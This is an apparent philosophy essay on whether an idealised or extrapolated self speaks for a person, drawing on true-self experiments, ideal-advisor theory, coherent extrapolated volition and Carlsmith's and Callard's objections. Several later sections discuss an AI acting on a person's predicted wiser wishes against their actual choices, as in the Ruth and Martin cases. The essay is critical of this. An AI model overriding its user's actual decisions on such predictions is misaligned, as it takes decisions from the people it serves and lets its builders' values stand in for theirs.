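Medical ethics and the law traditionally favour the earlier wish, because the person formed it while still able to understand and weigh up the decision. Most participants in every group favoured the new wish. That majority was smaller among people deciding for themselves, who were also less likely to think that their future selves would still be their true selves.

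Toomey and colleagues think people know their own reasons and values better than anyone else's, so the contrast with a confused future self is more obvious to them. Participants might instead have wanted to be consistent with the preference they had just chosen and explained. But they had also chosen and explained one for their best friend, and they treated the friend almost exactly like the stranger. This supports the researchers' explanation, or at least the idea that thinking about oneself differs from thinking about others in more than how close the person is.

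The evidence on the true self is less consistent. When the patient now wanted treatment, people who saw more of the true self in the patient were more inclined to follow the new wish, whether the patient was a stranger, a friend or themselves. When the patient now refused treatment, the connection was weak for the stranger and undetectable for the friend and for oneself. If still being your true self gave you the authority to change your mind, it should support refusing treatment as well as asking for it. The difference may arise because people who see the true self in a happy patient mostly want that patient to live.

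These patients had lost abilities and had not become wiser or kinder, so the study can't show how much authority people would give to an improved self. Its results do suggest that people may give a changed self less authority when the present wishes it would overrule are their own rather than someone else's. Participants in the nobleman and data experiments judged only other people's cases, so those results may overstate how willing they would be to let a changed version of themselves decide.

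### Parole for a man with new values

Someone who can claim his earlier self's rights should presumably also answer for his earlier self's crimes. In the story by Gomez-Lavin and Prinz about the prisoner James Wilson, people were readier to grant parole if his values had changed than if he only wanted to avoid going back to prison. The first of their two experiments had 120 participants. On a scale from 1 (very different) to 7 (exactly the same), they rated how far Wilson was the same person as when he entered prison. The average was 2.05 if his values had changed and 3.05 if they hadn't. On another scale, where 1 meant "definitely grant parole," the averages were 2.10 and 3.03, a difference of d = 0.60. They also thought that the man with new values more clearly deserved release, by about half a standard deviation. (The article prints d = 0.94 for this, but the averages and their spread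 give 0.50.)

In both versions, most participants would have granted Wilson parole. Participants clearly assumed that his new values were good. They rated his present character at 5.47 out of 7 when his values had changed and 4.42 when they hadn't, but rated his character at the time of his arrest about the same in both versions.

Gomez-Lavin and Prinz tested statistically whether people favored parole for the man with new values only because he posed less risk. People did think he was less likely to feel an urge to offend. But their judgments of how much he was still the same person accounted for about two-thirds of the effect of his new values on parole decisions. Once the model included those judgments and judgments of what he deserved, the perceived risk of another crime no longer independently predicted who would grant parole.

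This makes it less likely that risk is the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that a change of identity is. Participants answered all these questions together, so some may have decided that Wilson should go free and then described him as a very different man. The question about sameness may also mostly measure how thoroughly he has reformed. The two versions differed most in how good a man people thought he now was, and Gomez-Lavin and Prinz didn't include this in the model. People may have both favored his release and called him different because he had become good.

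In the second experiment, 181 people read what the parole board had decided and rated its decision from 1 (completely defensible) to 7 (not at all defensible). When Wilson's values had changed, the average rating was 2.19 for granting parole and 4.18 for refusing it. When only his behaviour had changed, the averages were 2.98 and 3.34, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz say that participants rejected the refusal when Wilson's values had changed, but 4.18 is so close to the middle of the scale that it would be more accurate to say they were divided about it. Still, whether the board granted or refused parole certainly mattered more to people when Wilson had new values.

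Gomez-Lavin and Prinz chose parole because more direct questions hadn't worked. In pilot tests, people judged that an offender had changed substantially but still wanted to punish him, even for something as mild as cheating on his taxes. The researchers think a strong desire for retribution was hiding the effect on responsibility. The pilot results could also mean that changing character does little to reduce responsibility, and that people are simply willing to parole a reformed man. The pilot tests counted against a simple memory theory of responsibility, because participants didn't excuse a man who had forgotten his crime.

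### Keeping the rights and losing the blame

Together, the experiments seem to let an improved man count as the same person or a different one, whichever favors him. The generous nobleman can release his wife from a promise she made to him because he is still the same person, but the reformed Wilson needn't serve the rest of his sentence because he is now a different one.

Tobia's findings and those of Gomez-Lavin and Prinz don't strictly contradict each other. Tobia compared a man who had improved with one who had got worse, while Gomez-Lavin and Prinz compared a man with new values to one who still had his old ones. None of their prisoners got worse. Someone who improves could seem less changed than someone who declines, but more changed than someone whose values stay the same. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz also say they weren't studying numerical identity, and Wilson can be the same individual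 who killed another driver while being very unlike him.

Why should becoming very unlike an offender reduce what someone deserves? Parfit thought that a convict deserves less punishment if he is only weakly connected to himself at the time of the crime, and perhaps none if the connections are very weak. For this purpose he considered character more important than memory. But these connections weaken whether a person changes for the better or for the worse. Suppose a gentle man goes to prison for stealing to feed his family, and eight years later he is a sadist. On Parfit's view he too deserves less punishment for the theft, but probably few participants would agree.

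The belief in a good true self would explain judgments of the reformed prisoner better. If people think Wilson was good deep down all along, they would see his new values as part of his true self, which his crimes never fully expressed. They would then consider him the same man in the deepest sense and also less to blame. This fits the earlier finding that people blame a man less for smashing a window in uncontrollable anger, which they may not see as coming from his true self. The same explanation predicts that people would not be lenient toward the sadist.

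Participants may instead side with the better man and describe his identity accordingly. Calling the nobleman the same person lets him help the peasants, and calling Wilson a different person lets him go home. Bart's view stops the cruel man from getting his way with the data. If participants do reason this way, their judgments of sameness partly reflect who they think should decide rather than explaining it, which would seriously weaken those judgments as independent support for an improved person's authority.

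Someone can also become less blameworthy and still be responsible. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz discuss the objection that participants may have thought Wilson was fully responsible for the death but deserved no further punishment. They acknowledge that their questions can't distinguish this view from the view that he was less responsible. A question about compensation might distinguish them. If moral improvement weakens a person's connection with everything he did before, the reformed Wilson should owe the dead driver's family less than the unreformed Wilson does. People may well say that he owes just as much, and expect him to be more willing to pay. Scrooge begins to make amends to his underpaid clerk as soon as he reforms, and readers would think less of him if he said that another man had underpaid the clerk.

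## Philosophical arguments that an idealised self speaks for you

People's judgments about the nobleman and the prisoner show whom they would allow to decide, but those judgments could be mistaken. Some philosophers have argued that the wishes of a better-informed version of you determine what is good for you. They begin by observing that people can want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. If whatever she now wants were good for her, the marriage would be good for her.

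### Advice from a better-informed self

One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that her good depends on what she would want if she knew the facts. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, co-written by crazy88, traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and quotes Peter Railton's 1986 version. For Railton, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no mistakes in reasoning or in choosing means. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) was resisting the common view that morality is merely subjective. On his account, what is good for someone is a matter of fact, even though it depends on that person's psychology.

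Railton's wording involves two versions of the person, one who gives advice and one who receives it. A simpler theory, on which you should want whatever your informed self wants for himself, fails even in trivial cases. If you want to see a film, it is worth looking up when it starts. Your fully informed self already knows, so he has no wish to look it up, but he would advise you to. Differences of character cause the same problem. A perfectly patient version of a short-tempered man might stay and finish a family argument, but he would advise the real man to go for a walk.

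An advisor doesn't have to be you to give you good advice, since a doctor can know better than you what is good for you. So these theories could be right about your good without showing that the advice expresses your own will. The advisor is connected to you because he starts from your own desires. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind such theories, which is that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to her own.

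The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a fully informed advisor could fail this test. In his review of her article, Norlin (1995) illustrates her objection with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this hurts them, her advisor must be able to empathise with them. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like it. Norlin replies that whether real people would care what their advisors want is an empirical question.

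Rosati's example also shows that it is hard to give someone more information without changing their character. The advisor had to become kinder than the woman in order to know what her friends feel, though nobody intended that change.

Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify a person with her present motives, so they can't properly answer questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were gentler, her advisor can take that wish into account. This reply works only for people who have such ideals.

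### Weighing lives you have not lived

An ideal advisor also has to compare the lives you might lead, and Rosati doubts that one person could. Unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity changes your tastes, because you would develop some feelings and stifle others. Someone able to appreciate both lives fully would have to be so changeable that he had no personality of his own from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks this makes such an advisor hard to imagine but not impossible. He adds that the problem is smaller if the advisor needs to know only what the person is capable of knowing.

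In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) calls the approach "unworkable." As crazy88 explains, Sobel's argument assumes that you can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. The advisor would therefore have to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But he would then be judging each life from a very different standpoint from the one he had while living it, and the process might drive him mad. He might also find ordinary human life so limited by comparison that he thought you would be better off dead. And since his outlook would change over time, there would be many advisors, with no obvious way to settle their disagreements.

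*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate by the writer gwern, answers that Sobel demands an advisor who never makes a mistake. We compare lives roughly all the time, and a rough ranking can be good enough. For the problem of disagreement, crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament of computer-simulated versions of you, who would vote and make trades. These versions would have developed from different starting points and along different paths. They wouldn't need to forget anything, but none would have lived every life. And if most of your possible lives would drive you mad, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad too.

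In a comment on crazy88's article, Yudkowsky questioned whether living a life is the right way to judge it. If he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would prefer an advisor who knows what each life is like and judges it by his present values.

That keeps the advisor's standpoint recognisably his, but it creates a difficulty for moral improvement. If the addict's enthusiasm doesn't count because it comes from changed values, it is unclear why a saint's enthusiasm for kindness should count. One possible answer is that most people want to be kinder and don't want to be addicts.

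### What each clause of coherent extrapolated volition means

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), relies on that answer. It resembles an ideal-advisor theory, but crazy88 points out that its purpose is different. An ideal-advisor theory defines what is good for you, so it has to give the right answer in every case. CEV is a method for an AI to find out what people value, and it only has to be accurate enough.

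Yudkowsky introduces the word "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, but says his volition is for box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. His proposal applies this idea to humanity as a whole through a list of conditions.

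*Knew more* covers cases like Fred's. The correction replaces a false belief and leaves his aim of getting a diamond as it was.

*Thought faster* corrects poor reasoning about how to reach a goal. For example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought he would see, and prefer, a simple way. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to mean thinking better, and he warns that the results may become harder for the actual person to understand.

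The condition that we "were more the people we wished we were" can change a person's aim itself. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people. This is an excuse, and his real motive is hatred. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

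The example is persuasive largely because Fred's plan is already wrong by his own beliefs. The correction removes a motive he disowns, without giving him a new ideal. It would be harder to say that mercy was Fred's volition if he thought hatred was an excellent reason to kill.

The phrase *had grown up farther together* is there because people form their values around other people. The AI therefore has to model how people would influence one another, rather than what you would become if you made all your decisions alone. It may leave out influences that people would not want it to include.

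The next two conditions concern disagreement. The AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes *converge* and *cohere*, and leave options open where it cannot predict what people would decide. A strong and settled wish among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to prevent the destruction of humanity, so it should do that, but people would go on disagreeing about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone.

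Finally, the AI should extrapolate and interpret people's wishes *as we wish* it to. Before working out what Fred's desires imply, it should work out which of them he would want it to count. It should also be able to rewrite the whole procedure, or replace it with something other than extrapolation, if people would want that. Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic," a starting point for finding out what arrangement people would choose.

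Arbital's later restatement lists three ways to extrapolate an individual: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and better self-knowledge with some increase in self-control. A wish to be better no longer has its own heading. But self-control can change what someone does as much as a new ideal can, and the page also raises the question of which parts of a person should control which other parts.

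### Reasons to defer and reasons to stop

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for letting extrapolated wishes guide a powerful AI. One is that doing exactly what people ask can hurt them, as giving Fred the empty box he asked for would disappoint him. Another is that moral views improve. Segregated buses seemed normal to many people within living memory, and some practice that seems harmless today may horrify our descendants. An AI with a fixed list of today's principles would preserve our mistakes. Yudkowsky guesses that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

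He also wants a rule that people with opposed values could recommend to each other. He imagines Islamist terrorists who worry that they might be mistaken and ask how they would advise an atheist programmer building such a machine. They can't expect him to follow the Qur'an, but they could ask him to build it around what he and everyone else would want if they knew more and had grown wiser together. By the same reasoning, the terrorists should follow this advice themselves. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can agree on the experiment that would settle it.

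None of this shows that the wiser people's wishes are already ours. The argument from moral progress gives us a reason to trust wiser people, whoever they are, and the argument about the terrorists gives people who disagree a reason to accept a common procedure. Yudkowsky ties the result to us by saying that it has to come from human minds, and that if you imagine a terrible outcome and recoil from it, your revulsion is also part of what the AI extrapolates. But that revulsion is a judgment you can make today, unlike the approval of a much-changed successor.

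The essay gives three measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted. *Spread* is how unpredictable the answer is. *Muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. He would readily agree with a result at a short distance, find one at a medium distance obvious only after a long education, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

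All three should make the AI more cautious, especially about positive action. Yudkowsky says it should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that might justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake. Later in the essay, however, Yudkowsky worries that these rules would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt, and he no longer treats them as necessary in the initial procedure.

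Other safeguards apply before the AI starts to act. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. The programmers might also appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers may switch the AI off, but they must not steer it towards results they like, and they should limit themselves to about three attempts at the design.

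These precautions can't guarantee a kind result. Yudkowsky thinks most people have some wish to be better, but he calls his evidence for this worthless. He accepts that if only a fifth of humanity cared about fairness even after extrapolation, the rest might vote for terrible things.

He also writes that "A CEV has no moral authority," and that he would have no duty to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. He prefers an AI that helps people without arguing with them, so that they keep working out their own philosophies. This is more modest than claiming that your extrapolated self knows what you really want and may overrule you. But the machine would still act on its conclusions while people who disagreed with them kept thinking.

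### One wish, corrected three times

Yudkowsky designed his procedure for humanity's largest choices, but its steps are easier to tell apart in a small, private choice. Suppose Ruth has inherited a flat and tells an AI to sell it this week to a buyer who has offered £150,000. She wants the money for a cottage by the sea. She believes the flat has dry rot, she hates waiting, and she doesn't care what happens to Mr Hale, an old man who has rented it for thirty years and would have to leave.

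The AI knows that the surveyor confused the flat with the one next door. There is no dry rot, and another buyer would pay £200,000. If Ruth knew this, she would refuse the first offer. The corrected wish is hers because it serves the same aim and reflects how she already weighs things. She would agree as soon as she saw the correct report.

The AI also knows that prices rise in spring, and that waiting three months would bring in another £30,000. Ruth has heard this but is too impatient to think about it. If she did, she would realise that she can't move before the summer anyway, and she would wait. Her aim would be the same, so the wish to wait is also hers, though she may need some persuading. But if she has thought it over and would rather lose £30,000 than spend three months worrying about the flat, her impatience is one of her preferences. Thinking faster would not turn her into a Ruth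 who waits, because that Ruth would have different priorities.

The case of Mr Hale is different because Ruth has no false beliefs about him and has made no mistake in her reasoning. A more compassionate Ruth would give up the cottage and let him stay for the rest of his life. As with Scrooge, the fact that she is the same individual doesn't give her wishes priority over those of the actual Ruth. The compassionate Ruth would be glad of her choice, but that isn't enough either, because if someone made Ruth greedier, she would be glad of that afterwards too.

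Ruth's own view of the kind of person she should be could still make the compassionate wish hers. Perhaps she is ashamed of her coldness and has wanted for years to be more like her mother, who kept Mr Hale's rent low. Letting him stay would then fulfil a wish she already has, even though it would defeat another. If instead she thinks pity is a weakness, becoming more like the person she wishes she were would not make her compassionate. An AI that added compassion anyway would be following its designer's ideal of a good person instead of hers.

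The second Ruth might become compassionate without anyone correcting her character directly. If "knew more" includes vividly understanding what it would be like for Mr Hale to lose his home, she may begin to care about him, much as Rosati's advisor had to. It is hard to say whether this counts as learning a fact or becoming a different sort of person, so an AI could produce a very different Ruth while claiming only to have informed her.

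Even the ashamed Ruth wants the cottage, and she may wish to be kinder without having imagined how much that would require of her. Yudkowsky's rule about "yes" and "no" helps somewhat, because it requires less confidence to warn her that she will regret evicting Mr Hale in a hurry than to conclude that she wants to give up the cottage for him. If the helper were a friend and not an AI, and Ruth still wanted to sell after hearing the arguments, Yudkowsky's everyday rule would leave the decision to her.

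### Who decides what counts as ideal

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that value depends on our attitudes should want to improve those attitudes first. In a passage that *Against utilitarianism* quotes, he compares our attitudes to a watch. We charge a watch's battery so that it will show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason to charge it. Likewise, if Ruth's attitudes make things good for her, it isn't obvious what would be wrong with her present ones.

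Enoch's question is easier to answer for people who think that things are valuable whether or not anyone desires them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, cites James Griffin's view that it is reasonable to desire only what is already desirable, valuable or good. On that view, Ruth's better self would be like a well-charged watch, a reliable guide to something that doesn't depend on it. Ruth would then have reason to listen to her better self because that self is right about what is valuable, rather than because it is Ruth.

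The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was long inclined to accept that your idealised attitudes determine what you should value, but he came to doubt that they can. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could become smarter and keep that goal. People have no such clearly stated goal, only a jumble of desires, habits and principles that often conflict. Idealisation is supposed to turn these into a consistent set of values, but different methods might produce different sets, so somebody has to choose the method.

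Carlsmith points out that a being with full information would be very strange, which makes full information a less neutral choice than it looks. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to build vast and intricate patterns of light for reasons no human could understand. This being tells him that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith knows that he would agree if he became this being, but that doesn't tell him whether it has discovered something precious or gone badly astray. In a more ordinary case, an altruist learns that reading a novel containing no falsehoods would turn her into an egoist. She would now call that change brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would call it an insight. The facts about the novel don't settle whether her ideal self should be one who has read it.

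She might choose the method based on her present wishes, but her wishes about the method may also conflict or be mistaken. Carlsmith also asks why a wish about what kind of person to be should take priority over an ordinary desire, when both are wishes. For the ashamed Ruth, it isn't obvious why her wish to be kind should take priority over her wish for a cottage.

If Ruth lets her idealised wishes choose the method of idealisation, the argument is circular, like telling a group to pick the best voting system by a vote under the best voting system. She could require only that her ideal self approve of the method that produced it, but that is too easy to satisfy. If someone brainwashed Ruth into caring only about paperclips, she would probably approve of the brainwashing because it led her to value paperclips. Zhuang (2025) raises a similar problem for Railton's theory, arguing that it either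 struggles to give people a reason to follow their informed selves or becomes circular.

Yudkowsky recognised part of this difficulty, writing that you can't define wisdom by asking what you would choose if you were wiser, but you can ask how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster. This gives the process a starting point that doesn't presuppose wisdom. But it assumes that adding knowledge is a neutral first step, and the altruist's novel suggests that it may not be.

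Carlsmith objects that there may be no single answer to what your idealised self would want. If Ruth first spends a month learning about Mr Hale's life, she may come to see the cottage as a selfish luxury. If she starts instead by learning how little her own old age is likely to offer without a cottage, she may decide that she has done enough for a tenant. The order in which she learns these things could change her conclusion, even if she ends up with the same information.

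Perhaps most routes lead to the same place, but nobody has shown this. Carlsmith also considers tolerating some disagreement among your ideal selves. They might disagree about a great deal and still all reject a life spent eating bricks. Such agreement could be enough to identify some mistakes, which fits Yudkowsky's idea that a warning needs less support than an instruction.

Carlsmith's remaining objection is that the theory makes people too passive. If you always try to match what an ideal self would choose, that self still has to choose, and it can't do so by looking up what it would choose. Somebody eventually has to make a decision that doesn't copy an earlier one. A friend was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self. He concludes that people partly create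 themselves through their choices, even before they have all the facts, and that ideal selves can advise them but can't do this for them.

Readers who discussed the argument with Carlsmith defended more limited uses of idealisation. One agreed that it fails as a definition of what is good, but thought it could still be a useful guide if people took small steps and, after each one, approved the next. They might start by removing the risk of extinction or some destructive kinds of conflict, so that they could think better about the rest. The reader also warned that even early steps could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Carlsmith found this version reasonable. Ruth could follow it by getting the right survey and sleeping on her decision before asking what a saint would do.

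Another reader suggested treating the theory as a placeholder until we understand morality better. Carlsmith once thought of it that way, but no longer believes that "follow your idealisation procedure" is a clear enough instruction. A third reader objected that some people have murderous values, which idealisation might not remove. Societies need rules against murder, this reader argued, whatever anyone's ideal self wants. Carlsmith granted that theories based on groups might explain obligations better. Mr Hale might add that his claim to stay in his home shouldn't depend on what Ruth would want after enough reflection.

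Another difficulty is identifying what in a person the procedure starts from. Carlsmith notes that it seems odd to ask what an ant or a rock would value if it had full information, and that explaining why people are different is harder than one might expect. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* begins with a similar question about a robot vacuum cleaner and argues that coherent extrapolated volition lacks a theory of what in a person can become wise.

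### Becoming someone with new values

Carlsmith leaves open how people can create themselves. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) starts from a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If your new values follow from your old ones, you have only worked out what you were already committed to, and you haven't really changed. If they don't follow, they came to you by accident or from outside, and you didn't change yourself. In Ruth's case, compassion might follow from ideals she already has, making the compassionate Ruth only a more consistent version of the old one. Otherwise, it seems to have happened to her, like the effect of a pill.

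Callard rejects two explanations of how people give themselves new values. The first is that they step back and approve or disapprove of what they find in themselves. But Ruth can judge her values only by the values she already has. If she notices that her coldness fits badly with the rest of them, she learns that she ought to be kinder, but that doesn't yet make her kinder. The second is that people train themselves, as someone who wants to be healthy joins a gym in the hope of coming to like exercise. This works because he already values health, so it can't explain where a new basic value comes from. Likewise, an investment banker who goes to clown school after wanting to since he was a teenager has resisted his parents' pressure but has had little to learn about what he wants.

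Philosophers often compare a person to a boat that its sailors must rebuild at sea, because people can't step outside their own character to repair it. Callard accepts the comparison but denies that the boat has to keep its shape, since the sailors could turn a rowing boat into a warship one plank at a time.

Agnes Callard calls the process of learning to value something new "aspiration". For example, someone hears a concert and suspects there is more in classical music than she can yet appreciate. She takes classes, listens to pieces that bore her, and relies on people who already love the music. An inkling of its value guides her, but she can't yet say exactly what she is looking for, so she isn't carrying out a plan that follows from her old values. Years later, she may say that this appreciation was what she was after all along.

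In Callard's view, the person someone is becoming sets the standard for the person they are now. The earlier self is "not the lender but the borrower of normative authority." This doesn't require the future to cause the past, because the earlier self's desires and efforts can explain what that self does. But whether those efforts succeed depends on a value that only the later self will fully grasp.

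This reverses the relation that the young Russian nobleman tried to set up by binding his older self with a promise. But Callard doesn't give every later self authority over every earlier one. Someone who carefully decides to stop smoking is better placed to judge than he will be when he craves a cigarette, so his earlier decision should stand. Authority seems to go to whichever self better grasps what matters, though the nobleman and his wife would presumably disagree about which self that was.

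Aspiration explains well how the compassionate Ruth's values could be new and still be Ruth's own achievement, without requiring her to have been compassionate deep down. Callard says that while you are working on yourself there may be "as yet, no real you." But Ruth has to have begun this work. If she visits Mr Hale because she suspects she is missing something, her future compassion already guides her a little. If she feels no such pull, the compassionate Ruth is only someone she could become.

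An AI also couldn't do this work for her by predicting the result. Callard contrasts aspiration with medicine, where a patient who wants a cure can rely on a doctor to know how to produce it. A teacher can help an aspirant but can't understand the value for her, because understanding it is what she is trying to do. She can't even be sure that she wants it until she is no longer an aspirant. An AI might correctly predict that after ten years of such efforts, Ruth would let Mr Hale stay. If it acted on that prediction today, it might well do the right thing for him, but Ruth would not have learned to care about him.

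People can presumably also work towards values that are not worth having. A young man who admires a ruthless gangster might suspect he doesn't yet appreciate what the gangster sees in power. He could study and imitate the gangster, and suppress his pity until cruelty came naturally. The change would be his own work in much the same way as Ruth's, and his later self would see his earlier scruples as something he had outgrown.

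## Whether the experiments support the authority of an extrapolated self

The compassionate Ruth and the young man who taught himself to be cruel would both look back on their changes with approval, so their approval can't show which change expressed the person's own will. The experiments seem to offer a way to tell them apart. Most people would presumably say that Ruth had become more truly herself and that the young man had lost touch with who he was. Someone who wanted to use such judgments to give an extrapolated self authority could argue as follows:

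1. People judge that a morally improved you is still you, or even more truly you.
2. What your true self wants is what you really want.
3. Extrapolation finds out what that self wants.
4. So what extrapolation finds is your own will.

Yudkowsky doesn't make this argument, and he published his proposal ten years before Strohminger and Nichols published their experiments. But the argument is a natural way to connect the experiments with his claim.

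### Testing the steps

The first step combines the finding that an improved you is still you with the finding that it is more truly you. The first finding has good support, since over 90% of Schwenkler and colleagues' readers counted one person in the story about Phineas, whether he became kind or cruel. It therefore supports the wishes of a worse future you just as well. Only the second finding favours a better future you, and the evidence for it is less clear. Lee and Feldman's participants attributed most improvements to the true self, but also just over half of the declines.

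Whether the second step is plausible depends on what "true self" means. *Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe 2023) describes a notion that many philosophers use, in which a person's true self is a fairly stable and coherent set of judgments about what matters, strongly held and central to her outlook. It makes sense to say that she really wants what these judgments favour, but they needn't be good. If Ruth has firmly believed for forty years that pity is a weakness, her true self in this sense is pitiless.

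Participants in the experiments evidently meant something else by "true self", because they often found goodness in characters who firmly rejected it. The argument works only if the phrase means the same thing in both steps, but the first step is plausible if it has the participants' meaning, and the second if it has Ben-Moshe's.

A defender could reply that ordinary people take the second step themselves. Newman and his colleagues found some sign of this when they asked people what a man valued, but telling participants that he was good or evil at his core had almost no effect on their answers. Even a large effect would show only that people reason this way. The researchers were studying how moral values influence beliefs about other people's minds, and that influence is a reason to be careful with those beliefs.

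None of the experiments tests the third step. Experimenters told participants how a character had changed, whereas an AI would have to predict it. Ben-Moshe also points out that evidence about a person's true self comes mostly from what she has long valued, while evidence about her ideal self concerns what she would come to value with more imagination or more consistent views. Extrapolation is meant to identify the ideal self, which can differ from the true self, so even a perfect prediction of Ruth's ideal self could be wrong about her true self. She may also have several ideal selves if Carlsmith is right that the order in which she learns things could change her conclusions.

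The conclusion depends heavily on the word "really." The ashamed Ruth wants to be kind and also wants the cottage, and both wishes are hers. Saying that she *really* wants to be kind means that this wish should take priority. That may be right, but it assumes the authority that the argument was supposed to establish.

### Two builders and one man

Even if someone fixed these steps, the extrapolated self could still depend on who was looking for it. Lee and Feldman confirmed that liberals and conservatives each tend to find their own values in the same character's true self. People who build AI systems also have political views, which could influence the extrapolated self they find.

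Suppose Martin belongs to a conservative church and is attracted to men. After thinking about it, he believes that acting on the attraction would be wrong. He is offered a job in a distant city, where he could live openly but would lose his congregation, and he asks an AI what he would choose if he were wiser. Two companies have built systems to answer such questions. Both systems have his diaries and messages, and they don't differ on any fact about him.

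The first builder is a liberal who thinks the attraction is Martin's own and the belief is something his parents taught him. Her system gives the simulated Martin more knowledge, including long acquaintance with happily married gay couples. It also improves his reasoning, so he faces arguments he has been avoiding. The simulated Martin leaves the church, so the system recommends that the real one take the job.

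The second builder, a conservative, sees the belief as Martin's deepest commitment and the attraction as a temptation. His simulated Martin learns more theology, gets to know men who have lived contentedly by the same rule, and gains self-control, and he stays. Each simulated Martin is glad of the result and says he has finally become himself, and each builder thinks the other has brainwashed Martin.

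This can happen even if both builders are honest. They had to decide which of Martin's inclinations were obstacles, what he should learn first, and when he had learned enough. They can't check the result against the ideal Martin, because he doesn't exist. They can only judge whether the simulated man looks like a wiser Martin, and the experiments suggest that they will disagree.

The evidence for this is limited, since liberals and conservatives disagreed much less about some of Lee and Feldman's stories than about others. Researchers can't randomly assign political views, so something else about the two groups may explain part of the difference in their judgments. Participants also judged strangers from a few sentences. Builders who knew Martin well might agree more, although they would also have more information about him to choose from.

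Both builders would presumably approve of Scrooge's change, but it doesn't take a superintelligent machine to work out that a rich miser should be more generous. Extrapolation would be most useful where people disagree about what is wise, which is also where the builder's values would make the most difference.

### Two ways to answer the objection

One answer is that Martin should be the observer. Yudkowsky's proposal already suggests this, since the AI is supposed to work out which of Fred's desires Fred would want it to count. Martin wishes he weren't attracted to men, so for now he favours the second builder's result. The first builder would have to accept that result even though it conflicts with her own sense of who he is. That may be hard for her, because liberals in the earlier experiment did not count a belief like Martin's as part of the man's true self.

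This answer makes the result Martin's own but loses much of the improvement, because he can judge possible selves only by his present values, including any that are mistaken. If someone had asked Scrooge on Christmas Eve to choose his ideal self, he might have chosen a shrewder miser. Letting a wiser Martin choose instead would bring back the problem of the two builders, because someone has to decide what makes him wiser.

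The other answer is that some values are correct, so at least one of the builders is wrong. Their disagreement doesn't rule this out, since people disagree about many questions that have a right answer. If the first builder is right about sexual morality, she may also understand Martin better than the second builder does.

But then her advice deserves to be followed because it is right, and it would be just as right if no version of Martin ever agreed with it. Her AI would act as a trustee with good judgment. Its designers could defend building such an AI, but they should stop saying that it does what Martin wants. They could say both that its advice is right and that it does what Martin wants if everyone, whatever they believed, had a real inner tendency towards the correct values. That would be remarkable, and people's belief in such a tendency is weak evidence for it.

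The builders would also still have to decide which of them is right. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that a society has a hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse. They think societies have ways of handling conflict, and so hold together despite disagreements that argument will not remove. They warn that aiming for alignment may mean that one group imposes its values on others. In Martin's case, a builder could impose values on one man at a time, while telling each man that the values were his own.

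### What the judgments can support

Researchers in experimental bioethics have tried to say when people's judgments should influence conclusions about what to do. Earp and colleagues call the simplest method parsimony. Under this method, if the people concerned consistently make a judgment that contains a moral claim, that claim deserves some weight, and anyone who gives it none has to explain why. *One R or the other*, a paper on dilemmas in animal research, adds that the judgment should first pass tests of its validity and hold up across different measures.

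People most consistently judge that there is one individual before and after a moral change. This judgment doesn't concern whose wishes should prevail, so appealing to parsimony can't turn it into support for either the earlier or the later wishes. Judgments about old promises and research data do bear on that question. Tobia's participants leaned towards letting a man decide if he had improved, and were less willing if he had become worse. If further studies found the same, parsimony would give some support to the principle that people may revise their earlier decisions after changing for the better.

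That principle wouldn't support the extrapolated Ruth, because it concerns people who have actually changed and are now asking for something, and the only Ruth who exists wants to sell the flat. The judgment that would support an extrapolated self is that an AI may act today on what someone would want if she were a better person, and none of the experimenters asked about that.

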